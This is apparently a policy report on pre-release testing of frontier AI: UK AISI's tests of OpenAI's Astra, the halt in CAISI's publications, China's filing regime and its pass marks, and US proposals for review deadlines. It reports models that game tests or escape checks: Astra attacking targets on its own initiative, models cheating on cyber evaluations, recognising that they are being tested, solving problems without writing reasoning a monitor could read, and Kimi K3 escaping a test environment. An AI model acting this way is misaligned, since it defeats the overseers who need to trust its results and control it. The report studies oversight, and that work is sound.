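What OpenAI changed as a result is much less clear. Before the launch, it strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions, including those the model takes on its own initiative. It also began monitoring for misbehaviour whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers. Either measure could reduce the danger that UK AISI found. However, OpenAI attributes the tighter internal controls to the Hugging Face break-in and its own assessment of Astra's cyber capability, and says that using Astra internally shaped the safeguards for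 customers. The test therefore found a serious fault before release, but there is no good public evidence that OpenAI changed the release because of it.

OpenAI could reasonably reply that the public version has cyber classifiers, while the tested version had none. The 29.2% figure is for the model without them, and is not an estimate of how often customers will see such attacks. To support that defence, someone would have to run the same simulation with the public safeguards on and publish the result.

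### What a short test misses

UK AISI also tried to assess how easily a human or another AI could monitor Astra by reading the reasoning it writes while working on a problem. Developers use that reasoning to catch misbehaviour. The testers found that Astra could, without writing any reasoning down, solve mathematics problems that take people up to 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. They concluded that Astra has capabilities that could help it avoid monitoring.

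UK AISI had found a warning sign, and the obvious next step was to test Astra as an agent carrying out long tasks with tools, but the institute could not complete those tests before the launch. It had what the system card calls "a limited amount of testing time", and OpenAI does not give the number of days. On long cyber tasks, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were also missing. The institute therefore made no claim about how well anyone could monitor the model overall.

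Short tests are also bad at finding rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of runs, ten independent runs will miss it about 90% of the time. Testers would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At the rates in the supply-chain study, ten runs would have had a 97% chance of catching the behaviour in Astra, but only a 48% chance of catching it in GPT-5.6 Sol. Behaviour that ten runs miss about half the time could still occur very often once millions of people use the model.

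More time helps less with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The outside evaluator Apollo Research found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of Astra samples when the model reasoned at length, according to Forkast. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as one of the limitations of its alignment results.

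Models can work out details about where they are being tested. In an experiment that AISI published in April 2026, an AI agent inside one of the institute's closed test environments identified AISI by name, despite initial countermeasures. It also inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look less safe. A model that recognises a simulation may attack because it believes nothing real is at stake, in which case the 29.2% figure would overstate what Astra does elsewhere. But that possibility doesn't safely excuse the behaviour, because models acted against real targets in the July incident. Testers can make a simulation more realistic, but the most realistic environment is the open internet, where a mistake can harm someone.

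Cheating makes even capability scores hard to interpret. In July, UK AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber evaluations. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of tasks, solving 50 honestly, passing 20 by cheating and failing 30. Its score is 50% if the testers count cheating as failure, 70% if they count it as success, and 62.5% if they exclude the attempts where it cheated. None of these scores is obviously right, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly.

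METR, one of the outside testers of Mythos 5.2, had this kind of trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. It got three incompatible figures for the model and did not consider them robust. A law that required a review at a fixed time horizon would have to specify how to count cheating. Otherwise, developers and regulators could disagree about whether a model qualified.

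To detect cheating, testers have to examine how the model reached its answer. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the*, Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking is correct will miss any serious mistake the agent made along the way. Long tasks produce long records, and reading them takes time that testers could have spent running more tasks.

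A review can also go out of date soon after it ends, as Brundage and colleagues warned. AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. That difference could be luck, but the newer version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

The products built on a model also change. OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra system card on 29 September, 26 days after the release, to cover dots, a range of always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works unattended all day poses different risks from a model that waits for a question, even if the underlying model is the same. A tester who examined only the question-answering product would know little about how the agents behave over a week.

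Safeguards can also fail after testers have examined them. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a British minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release. Yet Amazon researchers found the jailbreak that led the US government to restrict Fable 5. The episode shows why access before release is a poor guarantee that safeguards will hold, though the test may still have been useful, since UK AISI may have found several worse jailbreaks that Anthropic fixed.

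### CAISI's money, leadership and silence

CAISI receives $10 million a year. The Associated Press put that at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls UK AISI the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Staff numbers are harder to compare. UK AISI already had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024, while the Associated Press calls CAISI "tiny" and reports that staff have left.

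CAISI has done useful work despite its small budget, as the ChatGPT Agent case shows. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), which strongly criticises the order, credits CAISI with more than forty evaluations. That total is a poor measure of their depth, since one evaluation might take an afternoon and another several months.

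CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign as director days after he started. Chris Fall succeeded him and left after three months. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reports that Arvind Raman, the director of CAISI's parent institute, then became acting director. He was still in that role in November. By then the government had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

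The Associated Press brought the halt in publications to wide attention that month, but the Wall Street Journal had reported it on 9 June. The Journal's article, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, says that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409. White House officials also had CAISI remove an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. CAISI kept testing models internally.

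Some officials objected that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. This is plausibly a case of one part of a government substituting for another. The security agencies behind the order's classified benchmarks may well know more about cyberattacks than CAISI does, and may test harder. But outside researchers can't check a classified evaluation for mistakes, as they could a published one from CAISI.

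Senator Ted Budd made a similar argument in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He praised the security agencies' expertise but asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers. Both CAISI evaluations he cited were of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Those reports help businesses decide which models to use, but reveal little about how CAISI handles an American model before its release.

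In July, AISI still published a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The assessment found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. But for American models, the halt removed the threat of publication, one of the few kinds of pressure a tester without legal powers can apply.

The centre's independence is now in doubt too. Two former officials told Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Either is possible, and it will be difficult to tell which has happened without published results.

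### When Washington asked to go first

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from Cairncross's office, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* says the stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

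This reason has some merit. Each additional organisation that holds such a model is another place it could leak from, and a government normally wants to protect its own networks first. If the American review were quick and left British testers enough time, the request would have done little harm.

In at least one case, though, the British testers had no time with a model before its release. Anthropic did not give UK AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, explaining that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee but noted that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, reported that Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model.

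Whether this was substitution depends on what the American agencies did with Mythos 5.1. If they tested it thoroughly, one good examination replaced another, and the loss was mainly a second opinion, which still matters given how sharply UK AISI and OpenAI disagreed about Astra. If they did little, a formal claim to priority displaced an actual test. The administration has published no results that would settle the question. The request clearly made public scrutiny less likely, because it put a tester that publishes behind agencies that do not.

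The administration later dropped the request, according to an 11 October Telegraph report retold in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). UK AISI was again among the testers when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. But the institute has no legal right to see an American model, so another request from Washington could shut it out again, despite its having the larger budget and the stronger public record.

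## China's compulsory filing before public release

American and British testers depend on developers agreeing to hand over their models, but Chinese developers have had no such choice since 15 August 2023, when the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), seven national authorities issued the measures, which cover services for the public in mainland China but not internal research and use.

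Article 17 requires providers to register certain models and pass a security assessment before releasing them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes these as models with "public opinion or social mobilization capabilities", meaning the rule is aimed at services that could sway what many people think or get them to act together. Because the rule selects models by their audience, a chatbot open to everyone probably has to go through the process even if it is harmless, while a company can use a far more dangerous model internally without filing anything.

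### How a company files

A provider must make two filings. In *Cybersecurity 2026*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), of the law firm Fangda Partners, explain that the algorithm filing goes to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and the generative AI service filing to its provincial office. The CAC then publishes lists of the services that have completed the process. A company that only builds an application on someone else's filed model has the lighter duty of registering with the local office. Products must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number.

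The security assessment is largely the company's own work. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, lets a company assess itself or hire an outside agency. The assessor records whether the service meets each provision, and the company submits the report with its application. If the company did the assessment itself, its legal representative, the manager in charge of the assessment and the manager in charge of the legal part must all sign the report.

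Under the 2024 document, a company that does not meet a requirement can say so in its report and either explain why another measure achieves the same effect or set out a plan for meeting the requirement later. The report's conclusion is then that the service "partially" meets the requirements. The document does not specify whether the regulator should accept such a report, so the outcome depends on the officials who read it.

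It is unclear whether those officials also test models themselves, and the CAC's latest notice does not say. They could use the 2025 national standard that succeeded this document, which its drafters offer to regulators as a reference. It includes methods suitable for an outside assessor, who would inspect records, interview staff and type questions into the service.

According to *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies one-on-one guidance. The city had completed filings for 216 large models by then. Two months is longer than the American window, but much of that time may be spent on paperwork and corrections. The figure is also an average for one city, and some companies may have waited much longer.

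### The test and its pass marks

The successor standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) calls it the de facto benchmark for filing a large model. The standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), lists 31 risks in five groups:

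- Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, or promoting terrorism or pornography.
- Nine concern discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, gender or age.
- Five are commercial violations, including infringement of intellectual property.
- Seven concern individual rights, including privacy, reputation and health.
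- Two, inaccuracy and unreliability, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information.

The company builds three question banks from this list and updates them at least once a month. The assessor draws a random sample from each bank.

| What the questions test | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers avoid all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
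| Whether the model refuses when it should | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers when it should | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

People must check one sample of 1,000 answers, and software must check another. The third question bank prevents a model from passing by refusing everything. It includes questions on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so the model must give acceptable answers on sensitive subjects.

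Suppose a company writes exactly 2,000 questions for the first bank, including the minimum of 20 on content that endangers someone's health. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about 10 of those 20. The model gives a harmful answer to all 10, and unacceptable answers to 60 of the other 990 questions. It still passes, with a score of 93%. It then refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%) and 12 of the 300 it should answer (4%), so it passes those parts too.

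This model fails every question about one risk and still meets the standard, because the 90% mark applies to the whole sample and no risk has its own minimum score. Each political risk needs at least 50 questions, or about 25 in the sample, so a model could fail every question on four of them and still reach 90% if it answered everything else acceptably.

The weak point is the question bank, because the company can raise its score by writing easier questions. The sample size is adequate, since a model that gives acceptable answers to 88% of the questions in the bank has at most about a 3% chance of scoring at least 90% on a random sample of 1,000.

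### Studying for the test

The standard encourages companies to train on this kind of question. For example, it suggests building a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, using the bank to "optimize the model", and then testing the model again. Assessors look for records of such measures. The sections on training and question banks don't require companies to keep their training questions separate from those used in the final assessment.

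Developers can also practise on public test questions. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) cites a set for generative AI services that Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute released in 2024. Both organisations helped draft the standard, as did Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

Some of this tuning is desirable, such as training a model to stop defaming people. But if a company trains its model on the same questions it later uses in the assessment, a high score may only mean that the model has learned the answers. Any fixed test has this weakness, which Volkswagen exploited when it programmed diesel cars to pass emissions tests. The documents show that companies can train on the assessment questions, but not how many do.

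### How many services have filed

The number of filings has grown quickly. Cui (2025), in China Daily, gives the totals from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) for 2023 and 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives those for 2025. The August 2026 figures come from ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), and the latest come from the CAC's own notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

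| End of | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | – |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

These are counts of services, and ABC Color cautions that they do not equal the number of models or companies. In September and October 2026, 133 services completed the national filing, or slightly more than two a day. The national office alone would find it hard to examine each service in depth at this pace, but provincial offices share the work, so the pace doesn't rule out careful reviews.

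The regulator's notice lists only successful applications. It does not give the number refused, withdrawn or still pending, so readers cannot calculate a pass rate. There may be few formal refusals if officials guide each applicant until it succeeds.

### Whether the filing changes what companies release

Turner Loesel, a policy analyst at the James Madison Institute, claims in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026) that Chinese officials turned a light registration requirement into a licensing regime by withholding approval until a model's safety and ideology satisfied them. He gives no source or example, and he was arguing against a similar review in the United States, so his account is weak evidence on its own.

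Apple's behaviour is better evidence that large companies take the filing seriously. A headline of 9 November 2026 in the financial outlet Yicai (2026) reported that Apple had completed the filing needed to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops in China. The regulator also polices products after release. The law firm Merits & Tree's monthly AI bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026), records that the first phase of an enforcement campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products by July, over six times the total filed or registered by October. The bulletin's summary doesn't list the violations, so some of these products may have skipped the filing while others broke different rules.

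The models themselves also show the influence of Chinese content rules. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty and found both refusals and evasive answers. It also cites 2025 research showing that DeepSeek's R1 censored political questions across languages, and that this censorship carried over to other models trained on its output. A filter on DeepSeek's website could not have caused this spread to other models, so the company probably trained the restrictions into R1.

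This evidence shows that companies change their models to suit the state, but not how much of this is due to the filing. Chinese law already banned much of this content before 2023 and penalised companies that carried it, so developers would have reason to censor their models even without a review. The filing probably adds to that pressure, because it forces a company to check its model before launch and makes three named people answerable for the result. The filing is therefore unlikely to be an empty formality for political content.

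### Content rather than dangerous capabilities

The filing does much less to measure whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. Neither danger appears by name among the 31 risks. A question about explosives could fall under the promotion of terrorism or the catch-all for other illegal content, but the company decides whether to write one. The minimums for each risk account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and 850 of those cover socialist values and discrimination. The company can distribute the other 870 as it likes.

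Even a good question about cyberattacks would test only whether the model gives a forbidden answer. A Chinese model could refuse all 300 questions in the refusal sample and still be able to take over a network like the one the UK AI Security Institute simulated.

TC260's 2024 document told providers to pay close attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to the risk that people might use AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But this advice was in chapter 4, and the required assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8, so a company could complete it without testing for any of these dangers. The main text of the 2025 standard leaves the advice out.

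The same gap exists for AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that China's rules cover a model's output more completely than any other country's, but do not cover agents at all. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) interprets the rules more broadly, because many agents are also generative AI services and so have to file. Both can be right, since an agent may have to file but be tested only on what it says. A bank of questions would be a poor way to discover behaviour like that of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which got around the restrictions of a UK AI Security Institute test environment in August 2026.

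Companies may run more demanding tests privately, but they rarely publish them. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released by 15 September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch. None of the major developers had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. These figures show that compulsory review has not led companies to publish evidence about dangerous capabilities. They don't prove that the filing displaced such tests, since developers might have published just as little without it.

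### Moves towards frontier risks

Chinese officials are paying more attention to these risks. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute, reported that it had evaluated 15 code-generating models and found two to be high risk. In May 2026, three government bodies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a danger of AI agents and tells developers to improve their ability to detect and block improper behaviour. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that work has begun on a mandatory national standard for agent safety. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

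It is uncertain how much of this the filing will include. The authorities have also started to build a safety benchmark for large models, but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the benchmark's concerns include data leaks and hallucinations, which are quite different from weapons and loss of control. The latest national AI Safety Governance Framework discusses models that deceive evaluators or conceal their abilities, but according to SemiAnalysis it imposes no compulsory duties based on what a model can do.

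*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) recommends something closer to a capability review. For risks whose consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers would test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, against thresholds set in advance. The report's contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and several state institutions, which suggests some support for the idea in China, although the report does not represent any government's position.

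So far, export policy seems to have done more than the filing to reduce dangerous capabilities. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed 40 additions to its list of controlled technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies must register any exports of these technologies while the ministry decides on the final list. The draft would ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, and could restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" language models.

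Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that, within weeks of the draft, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities. Alibaba also kept the weights of its newest Qwen model private. The draft may not be the only cause, since Z.AI had already carried out security reviews before it released GLM-5.3 in August. But the timing suggests that these companies limited their models' cyber abilities because their foreign sales were under threat. The filing does not require companies to measure those abilities.

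## Proposals for compulsory American reviews with a deadline

The American review tests models for hacking ability but is voluntary, unlike China's compulsory filing, which mainly concerns content. Since June 2026, two AI companies, a think tank and several members of Congress have proposed American rules that would make developers submit to tests or audits for dangerous capabilities. Congress had passed none of them by the start of December.

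### The proposals

OpenAI made the first of these proposals in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published on 3 June, the day after Trump signed his executive order. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines the blueprint provision by provision. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, examining what a model can do, how well the safeguards work, and what risk remains. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. Congress would set a time limit, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

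The compulsory evaluations would begin only once CAISI had the expertise and capacity to do them. OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks, such as California's SB 53.

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework about a week later. Khan describes it as a testing regime in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government can block or reverse a deployment that fails. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that third parties do the testing. The rules would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly income from AI exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026).

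In October, Anthropic privately gave a few congressional offices a draft bill based on this framework, and Politico obtained a copy. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to notify Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment, and Commerce could then ask a federal judge to halt the model.

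Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would write CAISI into law and require the largest developers to undergo audits twice a year. The auditors would be independent verification organisations, private companies that the government licenses to check developers. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which also relies on these auditors. The bill's text, published by Trahan's office, defines an assessment as a review of the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation of risks. An auditor could complete one without testing a particular model before its launch.

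Sexton (2026) criticizes this gap, among other things, in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way. He points out that neither bill requires anyone to decide before a model's release whether to block it. He wants either CAISI or licensed private auditors to answer the question "Is this model safe to release?", and a model that fails would stay off the market.

The American AI Security Act would require a review before release. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November. Before a model's first release, and again after any substantial modification, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. According to MeriTalk, the NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make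 chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The bill is therefore broader than the executive order, which selects models by cyber capability alone.

In the table below, a dash means that published summaries of the proposal do not cover the point.

| Proposal | Who tests | What they examine | Publication | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | The most capable models, before release | Developer publishes findings and its response | "Sufficient funding" for CAISI, no sum |
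| Anthropic's framework | Third parties | Very large models from the biggest developers | – | – |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private evaluators registered with Commerce | Developers and their frontier models, periodically | Developer publishes safety plans and reports on new models | Developers may pay evaluators |
| Great American AI Act draft | Licensed private auditors | The largest developers, twice a year | Developer publishes its safety framework | $100 million a year for CAISI, 2027–2029 |
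| Third Way's memo | CAISI or licensed private auditors | Frontier models, before and after release | As much as practicable | At least $100 million a year for CAISI |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Covered models, before release and after substantial changes | – | – |

### Government or private testers

Khan questions the preference for private auditors. OpenAI shares that preference, and its blueprint would add yearly private audits and periodic technical assessments to CAISI's evaluations. Khan compares this with FedRAMP, the federal programme for checking the security of cloud services, which uses private assessors because the government could not handle the volume itself. There are only about five frontier developers, so she thinks government staff could assess them directly. This might also be faster, because hardly anyone is yet qualified to audit frontier AI. It would avoid the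 conflict of interest when a company pays its own auditor.

Another reason Gottheimer prefers the government is that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it. Sexton is less sure. He worries that private auditors could become rubber stamps for the companies that pay them, but he also thinks they could protect decisions from political interference by the White House.

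Anthropic's draft tries to protect evaluators' independence by banning payments that depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That would stop a developer from buying a particular finding, but an evaluator who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Khan mentions two standard remedies, rotating auditors and having someone other than the developer select them.

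Supporters of government review also disagree about which agency should test the models. Dean Ball, the analyst who predicted that the executive order would become a licensing system, praised OpenAI for choosing CAISI. He argued that the way to prevent licensing was to have a civilian agency do mostly unclassified tests. The American AI Security Act gives the job to the NSA instead, which involves the same trade-off between expertise and openness as the executive order's classified benchmarks.

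### Who can stop a release

OpenAI would leave the decision to release with the developer. Khan recognises the advantage of having no single government censor between a company and the public. A developer that ignored CAISI's advice would still have to publish the findings and would remain liable for severe harm. She considers this workable for most of the framework but not for catastrophes. Compensation would not undo a biological attack, and publishing CAISI's warning would not prevent the release.

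The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, is less troubled by the missing veto. He expects that if a test result were alarming enough, national security officials would act whether or not a statute required them to, and developers would respond to informal pressure. The withdrawal of Fable 5, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, suggests that he was right about the officials. But relying on them would leave the real veto with people who have published no criteria for using it. Sexton wants a compulsory process because he thinks the Fable 5 decision looked arbitrary and possibly political.

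Sexton concedes that a president could use a formal veto against a company for reasons unrelated to safety. The FRONTIER Act has this weakness because it lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model by emergency order, even during development, after an auditor reports an imminent catastrophic risk.

Anthropic's draft bill would instead require a judge's approval to halt a model. Under the leaked text, the judge could do so only if the model created a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. CNA reports that no other federal agency could suspend the model.

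This test would be hard to apply before release. Evaluators can show that a model has a dangerous ability, as UK AISI did when Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated network. It is much harder to show that a model nobody can use yet creates an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage. Anthropic itself would have benefited from such a rule in June, when Commerce took Fable 5 off the market without going to court. Under the draft, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that the jailbreak threatened harm on this scale.

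Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued that the draft could make it harder to block dangerous models than it is under current law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write rules. He saw a reason to accept weaker powers, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse strong ones. He also thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act by giving auditors continuing employment and better access to information. His comments appear in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi).

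Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded that the aim was to let Commerce ask a court to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards" (quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). This standard is more practical than the one in the leaked text because an evaluator could establish both conditions before release. Cimino also said that Anthropic would reconsider the risk thresholds.

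### What happens when the testers are late

| Proposal | Time for the review | Who can stop a release | If the review is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Congress would set a limit | Nobody | Developer may release |
| Anthropic's framework | – | The government | – |
| Anthropic's draft bill | – | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | – |
| Great American AI Act draft | No review before release | No release decision required | Does not arise |
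| Third Way's memo | No length given | CAISI or the auditors | Not specified |
| American AI Security Act | 30 days, plus one extension of 30 days | NSA, through its recommendations | Developer may release |

Both proposals with a clear answer in the last column would let the developer release the model. Khan objects that OpenAI's rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest". If CAISI lost staff or received too many models at once, it would miss more deadlines, and developers would release more models before the government had finished testing them. A precautionary rule would normally delay a product until someone had checked it. Khan suggests either funding CAISI to match the number of evaluations or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension.

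Supporters of a deadline reply that an underfunded agency could otherwise hold up any release indefinitely, without finding a fault or even beginning a test. Sexton notes that developers release frontier models every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years, and sometimes decades, to act. A slow review can also make people less safe if it keeps a useful model from the staff who defend hospitals and power grids. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) makes this argument for OpenAI, where he is chief global affairs officer. Writing in July, after federal officials had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6, he asked for a consistent and repeatable process.

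OpenAI has a commercial interest in a short review, but people without one also see the value of a deadline. thezvi, who wants much tougher enforcement than OpenAI proposes, wrote that it was hard to argue against a compulsory evaluation with a time limit, provided that the evaluation did not block the release by itself.

Automatic release after a missed deadline is a bigger concession in the American AI Security Act than in OpenAI's blueprint. Under the blueprint, a late review would deprive the public of a warning, but CAISI could not have stopped the model anyway. Under the Act, a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model without doing so if the NSA finished late. A company that expected an expensive recommendation would therefore gain from delay, and an overworked NSA could not make it wait. MeriTalk's account of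 the bill doesn't mention any rule that would pause the deadline while the NSA waited for a developer's answers.

The reply to Khan gives a good reason to have a deadline, but it does not show that a model should be released if the agency misses it. Congress could instead make the agency justify any further delay to a court, which would protect developers from indefinite waiting without waiving the review. Congress can draw on its experience with new chemicals, which American law once let onto the market by default.

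### What each default does to a queue

A hypothetical example shows how much the default matters. Suppose five developers each submit a model every seven weeks, or about 37 submissions a year. Each review takes one team 30 days, so three teams can complete just over 36 a year.

If submissions arrive at regular intervals, the wait for a free team grows by about one day every seven weeks, reaching roughly a week after a year. Reviewers could remove the shortage by finishing each review a little over half a day early.

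The problem becomes much worse if one team leaves. Two teams can complete only about 24 reviews a year, leaving more than a third of the submissions unfinished. They could keep up by completing each review in less than 20 days instead of 30. The agency would then meet every deadline but test each model a third less, and counting missed deadlines would not reveal the decline.

A fourth team raises capacity to almost 49 reviews a year and lowers the load to 76.5%. That may still not be enough if developers launch at the same time to compete with each other. The next table shows what happens if all five developers submit on the same day every seven weeks and reviewers do not start a review they cannot finish in time.

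| Rule | Three teams | Four teams |
|---|---|---|
| Release after 30 days | 2 in 5 models released unreviewed, about 15 a year | 1 in 5 released unreviewed, about 7 a year |
| Refusal after 30 days | 2 in 5 models refused unreviewed | 1 in 5 refused unreviewed |
| One 30-day extension, then release | 1 in 10 models released unreviewed, about 4 a year | Every model reviewed on time |
| Extension until the review is finished | Every model reviewed, but the longest wait for a team reaches 47 days after a year and keeps growing | Every model reviewed, and the longest wait for a team stays at 30 days |

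With three teams and a strict 30-day limit, reviewers start on three of the five models immediately. They finish on day 30, when the limit expires for the other two. Those two reach the public unreviewed, even though all three teams then have no work until the next submissions arrive on day 49.

Refusal keeps the same two models off the market, although nobody has found anything wrong with them. Their developers would probably resubmit them at once, so this rule might have much the same effect as an extension, but with more paperwork.

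The 30-day extension lets four teams clear every model by using weeks when they would otherwise be idle, which is a strong point in favour of the American AI Security Act's timetable. A fifth team would achieve the same result without an extension, but each team would be idle for 19 days out of every 49. An agency might struggle to defend that idle time when Congress is looking for savings.

An extension cannot make up for a permanent shortage of staff. If the extension ended in automatic release, at least a third of the models would still reach the public unreviewed with only two teams. If the law instead extended every review until it was finished, a model submitted at the end of the first year would wait more than six months for a team.

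The number of submissions also depends on the rule for updated models. If developers had to submit a substantially modified model every five weeks instead of every seven, the total would rise to about 52 a year, more than four teams could review. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. These would reduce the number of reviews, but if they were set too high, a developer could make a model much more dangerous through several small updates without another review.

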